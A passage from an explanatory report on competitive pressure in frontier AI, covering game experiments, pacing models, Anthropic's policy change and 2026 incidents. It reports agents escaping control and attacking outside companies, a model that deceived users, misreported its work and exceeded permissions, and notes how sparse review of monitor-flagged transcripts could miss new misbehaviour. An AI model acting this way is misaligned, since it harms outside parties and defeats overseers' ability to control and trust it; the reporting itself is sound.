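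The paper takes its title from the finding that people took more risks when they fell behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, and it rose to 0.11 when the researchers left out one variable, the player's first-round choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. That may be because Unsafe choices had put them ahead, which would hide a real tendency to gamble when behind.

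The rules are another possible explanation. A player too far behind to win can't lose everything, so that player can earn a few pence by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe for this reason, rather than because they feared defeat. A company that trails its rivals doesn't have the same protection, because its model can still cause a disaster and the victims can sue.

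### From the game to real companies

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because nobody played alone or for a smaller prize, and the rivalry worked the same way in all three versions. It also left out the harm to other people that makes frontier AI a public concern, since a setback wiped out only the player's own earnings. Unlike the participants, companies have boards, lawyers, customers and regulators, and their launch decisions involve far more than £2. They also rarely see a rival's precautions as clearly as the participants did, because a rival may launch a model publicly without disclosing that it skipped a test.

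The game is better evidence about an assumption behind the race models. Han's conditional players copied their opponents by design, and real people seem to do something similar. In the riskier versions, participants often responded to a reckless move with another, although both players would have earned more by being careful. They were also more careful after a careful move, so a company that visibly takes precautions might lead some of its rivals to do the same.

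### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared how the 340 people and seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the game, using 60 records of play from each model. Both researchers from the human experiment worked on the study.

In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent. Google's three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, ranging from 73 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

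The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. It followed the game's incentives much more closely than people did. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

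Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three and nearly all of those from the two Claude models fell into two. The models' narrower range is less surprising given that they played against copies of themselves, and that 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 people.

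Language models may also not understand the game well. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 per cent. A model can therefore make moves that look sensible without being able to follow the race.

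In their instructions, the researchers told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference.

Adding competitors also didn't have the steady effect that the 2013 race model predicts. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

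Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in experiments on racing. A researcher testing a new regulation might conclude that races are mostly safe if they used GPT-5-nano, but mostly unsafe if they used a Gemini model. If a company lets AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, the agents may be about as cautious as the company tells them to be. But Pham and colleagues point out that a choice labelled Unsafe in a short game doesn't measure how safe a model is at real work.

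### When rivals can keep to a slower pace

If people copy each other's caution as well as their recklessness, two companies might slow down without a government forcing them to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out when this is possible. Calls in 2026 to slow down frontier AI prompted the paper.

Their model has two firms, each of which can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to an all-out race (1). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. As the gap widens, the risk of disaster grows or stays the same.

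In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how these rates compare with the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of racing. It is the constant rate of disaster at which racing would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing risk.

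| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Pacing means that both firms advance no faster than safety does, so each gives up 1 − g of its top speed. Each loses growth from its own slowdown but gains from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger is smaller than that, both firms would rather race. Without the gain from a rival's slowdown, a firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. Slowing down beside a rival that is determined to race is worthwhile only when the danger exceeds this larger amount.

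With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example the hazard is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. If a firm slightly ahead slowed down until its rival caught up and then resumed racing, it would earn 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. The loss is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to deter the firm from slowing down alone.

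Greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms have more to lose. Pacing is also easier when firms are more patient or safety research is faster, for similar reasons. The speed of safety research is fixed in the model, but if hiring more safety researchers would raise it, doing so would also make it easier for rivals to agree on a slower pace. Still, racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

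Firms can also wait too long to pause. If capability is already far ahead of safety, a leader that pauses has to wait a long time for safety to catch up, in constant danger and without growing, so it does better to keep racing.

The other threat to pacing is secrecy. If a firm can see its rival's models only when they are released, some time after they were built, the rival can break an agreement and race undetected in the meantime. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a six-month delay lets the rival build a lead equal to three months of top-speed work before anyone responds. When the danger is low, pacing fails even without a delay. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and when it is very high, pacing survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting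 on models before their release.

This differs from the 2013 model, in which knowing rivals' capabilities made the race more dangerous. Teams in that model chose their precautions once, so they could use the information only to cut safety by just enough to win. Firms that can change speed at any time can also use it to catch cheating and retaliate, and the threat of retaliation holds the agreement together.

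The model includes only the firms' own losses, so a race that suits both firms may still be bad for the public. In the model, both firms know exactly how far capability is ahead of safety and how dangerous the gap is. Real developers disagree on both points, and one that thinks the danger is small has no reason to pace.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about one firm acting alone. In their model, firms may each prefer a slower race but struggle to slow down. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose, on average, from achieving AGI. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's summary. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a company can usually change its own policy.

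### Moving compute into safety research

Neither of these models covers where a more careful company would find the extra resources. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), Gan asks whether the chips should come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan imagines a single company that starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Over 18 months its AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

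Danger rises as the AI becomes more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, and converts it into a probability of catastrophe:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator lets the company cut the value customers receive over the 18 months by up to 11.5 per cent. If customers give up a constant share of compute, safety research can grow from 5 to almost 15 per cent of the total while capability research continues unchanged. Using more of the extra compute early works better, because what researchers learn early reduces more of the later danger. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, falls from 75 to 51 per cent.

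Gan took the assumption of 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, the same policy reduces it to 14 per cent. The cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

The productivity of safety research is also an assumption. Gan set it so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the probability from 75 to 40 per cent, another figure from the same worked example. In the model, half of the normal progress in safety needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, so tripling safety compute speeds up learning by only about 37 per cent. The model therefore shows only that, if safety research were as productive as the example supposes, more safety compute would halve the danger.

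Even the starting shares are partly guesses. In the model, 55 per cent of all compute goes to research, including 5 per cent for safety, so safety gets about 9 per cent of research compute. Anthropic reported 6 per cent in its sample week.

Taking the compute from capability research instead would slow progress and give safety more time, but customers would wait longer for better models. The better choice depends on whether the chips can serve customers as soon as capability research ends. If they can, delaying that point does more harm than taking compute from customers now. If they can't, some of the compute should come from capability research too. The answer also changes if capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of compute at the start. Gan cites accounts from Anthropic in which at least 73 per cent of spending on compute went to something other than paying customers, which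 would favour taking the chips from capability research.

The model leaves out most of the race. It represents rivals only by a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late, and it assumes that the company's income is unaffected when customers get less service. If customers give up a constant share, their part of the compute falls from 45 to about 35 per cent. A real company that made this cut alone would keep up with its rivals in capability but would probably lose some customers to them.

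## 2026: The pledge to pause, the July incidents and the calls to slow down

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company can slow a whole race if its rivals believe it has made a binding commitment to be careful. Anthropic tried to make such a commitment with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, but withdrew the policy's best-known promise in February 2026.

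### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company compared with the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that passed a threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, needed the stricter safeguards of the next level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build more capable systems faster than it could meet the safety rules for them. It had not yet written many of those rules, because the higher levels covered systems that nobody had built.

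In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in responsible scaling policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The pledge always had an exception, though, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This later exception was in a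 footnote and resembled the clause about rivals that OpenAI went on to adopt.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, to its newest models in May 2025. The safeguards included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. When it announced its new policy, the company wrote that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost, but that it expected the higher levels to be much harder (Anthropic, 2026).

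### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever happened. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic would try to promote but would not commit to following alone.

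The promise to delay remained only in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields that affect international security.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
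| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The rule for a company in the lead matches the 2013 race model, in which a leader can take precautions only while its lead lasts. The rule for a race among careful companies resembles the strategy of Han's conditional players, who are careful as long as their opponents are. But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this second rule.

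Neither rule covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Race models predict the most danger in that situation, which may be the usual one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed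 by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models had begun to pass the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

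Even a company with no rivals would have struggled to interpret an ambiguous test or keep out a foreign intelligence service, but it could have responded to both problems by waiting. Anthropic believed that if it waited, it would be overtaken. In its own policy, the company gave competition as a reason for the change, which is strong evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise. The change doesn't show that any existing model became less safe, since Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

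### A broken promise or an honest one

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, took significant responsibility for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that this was the company's fault. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

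Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his AI newsletter, that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, in which case it expected to fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the openness of the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The old rules had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards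 or a pause.

In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the more dangerous of its internal ones. Outsiders may learn more from these reports than they did from the old promise. But Williams and Freund pointed out that a company would cause much less alarm by admitting unacceptable risk in a report than by actually stopping. They also worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Eleven companies had adopted similar policies after Anthropic published the first.

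### The July incidents

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside companies during tests by their developers. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 agents for weeks, and that hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies after it and a testing partner accidentally gave the agents internet access.

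The incidents are evidence that both companies had weak controls over their tests. Hurry may have contributed, but a company without rivals could also leave a system connected by accident. The companies' next actions are better evidence of whether they were racing, because safety now clearly meant losing training time.

### Pauses in training and a shelved model

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had halted its cybersecurity tests with outside partners and had paused, for several weeks, the riskier simulated environments in which its models practise tasks.

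Neither company made its pause conditional on a rival's, and both accepted idle or redirected work while their competitors were free to continue. But both had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and another attack on an outside company could have hurt them more than losing a few weeks of training. The pauses show that competition didn't prevent the companies from stopping to make repairs. They are weaker evidence about whether a company would stop before anything had gone wrong.

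In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time on its most capable models. An agent had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Within days OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched less than a month earlier.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model was not among the models whose training it had paused, and that it hoped to develop later models from the same base.

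Altman called the decision a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That makes it weaker evidence of a sacrifice. A programming assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Customers would soon have noticed, and developers tend to lose business over failures of this kind.

Even so, OpenAI went without an upgrade while its closest rival, Anthropic, was ahead, and it did not ask Anthropic to wait. Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position, since Anthropic had just released a better model. OpenAI could have shipped GPT-6.1 Astra with warnings, much as Google launched Bard as an "experiment" in 2023.

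OpenAI was less willing to accept a legal restraint that applied only to itself. That same week, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Unlike a voluntary pause, which a company can end whenever it likes, a court order might have lasted much longer without restricting OpenAI's competitors.

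### A letter from employees and an essay from Amodei

The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had already blamed competitive pressure for the difficulty of slowing down. They could not commit their employers to anything, but their statement is good evidence of how people inside the industry saw the problem, because they were willing to describe their own employers' predicament in public.

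Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that two things had changed his mind over the summer. The first was that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in as little as six months to a year, such a swarm might seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

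He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models gave researchers plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
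- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, not to slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would let companies do the safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, so his essay is in effect an offer to slow down together with other companies.

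Fudenberg and Koh suggested that outside evaluators could help make such an agreement possible, because they make it harder to race in secret. Admitting them has drawbacks for developers, though smaller ones than a delay. Mowshowitz later wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, because the companies also wanted to protect their trade secrets.

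Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same weekend and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that Altman and Musk had not endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

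The heads of four competing companies had now said that they would prefer a slower race, yet none of them announced a slower pace for his own company that weekend. The theory of collective action predicts this, but one would also expect it of executives who liked the idea of slowing down more than they liked what it would require. Their statements alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

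American competition law gives AI companies a partial excuse for not slowing down. Companies that agree to limit what they develop may be breaking it, and Amodei wanted a waiver to allow such agreements, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, in return, hold back its largest models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Because of the legal concerns, he didn't ask for a public announcement or commitment. But a law against agreements between companies would not stop one of them from slowing down on its own.

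### New models and a prospectus

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei's proposal did not rule out releasing Opus 5.5. He had asked companies to take adequate time over safety, not to stop training or selling models, and Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before he published his essay. Still, the release shows that the call to slow down changed little in its first weeks, as customers saw new models at much the same pace as before.

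Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 26 October it filed the required prospectus, a public document describing its business and risks. Mowshowitz, who read the full text, concluded that the company would admit evaluators even if other developers did not, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. He found that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

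The prospectus gave investors the competitive argument for moving fast six weeks after Amodei had publicly made the safety argument for slowing down. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic sincerely wants an agreement but expects to race without one. When the danger is moderate, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also want an agreement but race without one.

A prospectus is useful evidence because false statements in it can lead to lawsuits. But lawyers also use it to list everything that might go wrong, so a warning about falling behind is not a forecast. Tech Trenches also found a case of Anthropic slowing down in the same list of risks. The company had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it better from theft, and it warned that such measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors".

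### Six weeks and fourteen days

The public learned more about this delay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

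In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported Amodei's statement that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The pauses of August and September, by contrast, followed accidents. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone in February, but by the autumn it was voluntarily delaying a model without requiring its rivals to do the same.

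Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If two companies are three months apart, a six-week delay cuts the leader's advantage by nearly half, provided the finished model is also six weeks late. The model may be less late than that, because Anthropic could make up some of the time by preparing the training run more thoroughly or by using the chips for other research in the meantime.

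The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it was better at detecting misuse. Withholding a finished product probably costs more than postponing one that doesn't exist yet. The Mythos and Fable models of 9 November were already out, though, so Anthropic still had recent models to sell.

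Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for the training run or could check when it began. Anthropic alone would also decide when its precautions were good enough. The blog accepted that there had probably been some delay, because the prospectus mentioned it. It noted that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, so investors did not seem to regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. The rise is hard to interpret, because index funds had to buy the shares the same day.

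In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If that is right, this was a larger sacrifice than the six weeks, but the estimate of the lead is his own.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one. Earlier in November, the evaluation group METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

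Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between this and Anthropic's own 14-day wait roughly measures how much more Anthropic is prepared to do when its rivals have to do it too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and AI of critical ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add at most 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, closer to the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

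Even these totals are upper limits. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so progress slows but doesn't stop. Anthropic also decides which work is exempt as safety research, and projects that serve both purposes, such as the training on human ratings, would be hard to classify.

### Resignations and dismissals

Several safety researchers decided that such measures were too little or too late. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay. According to the Hindustan Times, he feared that Anthropic and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Another safety employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

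That same week, Anthropic disclosed another case in which a version of Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside system. It acknowledged that its models had shown a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Amodei said in September, and again in November, that the right choices by developers and governments could make the risk very small.

David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to adopt the careful planning and layers of backup used in those industries.

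Joshua Achiam of OpenAI answered that the core of Robinson's criticism was correct. He thought that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every AI organisation needed to improve. This was one employee's view, but employees rarely agree so openly with someone who has just left their company in protest.

Robinson's departure also revived the argument over iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of early releases. Miles Brundage, who had explained the collective action problem with two others in 2019, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought companies should learn from experience when there was no other way to learn, but that the phrase had become an excuse for releasing products with known faults. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" called the strategy a massive success. He argued that if AI turned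 out to be too dangerous to develop much further, people would have discovered this because of iterative deployment.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that week. Mowshowitz saw the dismissals as one sign of a poor safety culture, though he wrote that the company had felt forced to make them.

What the departing researchers said matters more than how many left. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four companies in March, so the loss of a few people hardly changes the ratio. Not everyone who left blamed the race. Coxon worried about what several companies were building at once. Robinson complained mainly about culture and missing expertise, and told an interviewer that alignment was failing because nobody knew how to do it, not for lack of resources or effort. By his account, ending the race would give researchers time but would not in itself provide the new science they need.

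### The argument about China

President Trump rejected the call to slow down within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In the 2013 model's terms, they were describing enmity close to its maximum, where losing the race is as bad as a disaster. Trump also did not think the dangers were real, telling reporters that the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he is right, slowing down has drawbacks but no benefits.

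Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. In November he called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. He wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips, protect American models from theft, and use the resulting lead to be more careful. He estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

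An article in The New Indian Express tested this plan against a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will take advantage. In the remaining case, which the article thinks Amodei has in mind, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up. The player behind stops sprinting if it comes to fear catastrophe more, not if it runs short of chips. The article therefore criticised Amodei for saying so much about export controls and so little about sharing evidence of danger with China.

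Export controls could make the United States safer even if China never slows, because in the 2013 model a longer lead allows more precautions however hostile the rivals are. But the controls also reduce trust, since an offer to cooperate is less convincing when it comes with a plan to stay ahead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

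Checking an agreement would also be hard. The New Indian Express pointed out that the nuclear test ban of 1963 covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but nobody has arranged for evaluators to work inside Chinese companies.

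### The argument from self-interest

Other critics asked who would gain from a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was profitable, ahead of OpenAI and about to sell its shares. Karpf concluded that governments should set the pace and the public should stop entrusting so much power to Amodei.

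Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the same complaint about Amodei's November proposals. He argued that only companies with large legal teams could comply with such rules, so the established developers would write them and shut everybody else out. He also objected that Amodei had written pages about keeping AI under control and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

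The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Compulsory audits and risk reports cost a large company relatively little and might well keep out a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a small developer with a very capable model could not expect to be spared.

A waiting period, by contrast, applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows whoever is in front and gives the others time to catch up. If Anthropic is the leader, the rule would hurt it more than most of its competitors. It might still gain if investors and customers came to see it as the responsible company, or if a slower race made its position more secure. Self-interest is a reason to check the details of Amodei's proposals, but they may be good for both the public and Anthropic.

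Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could assure each company that the others would follow the same rules, an assurance Anthropic said it lacked in February. But if governments adopted its standards, three of the largest developers would have written the rules for their competitors.

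## Does it matter that safety researchers are outnumbered?

Amodei wants to slow AI development so that safety researchers can catch up. Companies could also help by hiring more of them. That would work if safety research mainly needs people, but it may need chips, authority or good ideas more.

### Work that needs more people

More people would clearly help with checking what AI agents do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, describes how Anthropic oversees its own agents. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and another system looks through the records afterwards. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If each transcript took ten minutes to review, reading all 100,000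 would require more than 400 people working full-time.

Most of those transcripts are probably harmless, and with a good filter a small team of reviewers can be enough. But if the filter gives a new kind of misbehaviour low priority, reviewers who read 50 transcripts a week are unlikely to notice it.

A small field also leaves gaps in the research. Delaney and colleagues found almost no company papers on several topics, such as the dangers that arise when AI systems interact. More than half of the groups on McAleese's list have five people or fewer, so one resignation can end a line of research.

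Safety researchers also have to repeat some of their work because the systems they study keep changing. Anthropic's laboratory trials on biological risk took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. With more staff, the company could have run more trials at once, but each would have taken just as long.

Adding people to a safety team helps less if the team has no authority. In 2023, Google's head of AI governance overruled her team's assessment of the Bard chatbot shortly before its launch. A team twice the size might have written a more thorough assessment and still been overruled.

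Some critics therefore advise worried researchers not to take safety jobs at AI companies. They think these jobs can have almost no real influence, and that companies use them to look careful, fend off stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Others reply that safety researchers inside a company can see what it is doing, influence the capability researchers they work alongside, and warn the public if necessary. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's shortened tests came from people close to the testing. Still, the power to delay a launch would probably help safety researchers more than having extra colleagues.

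### What a few thousand people have achieved

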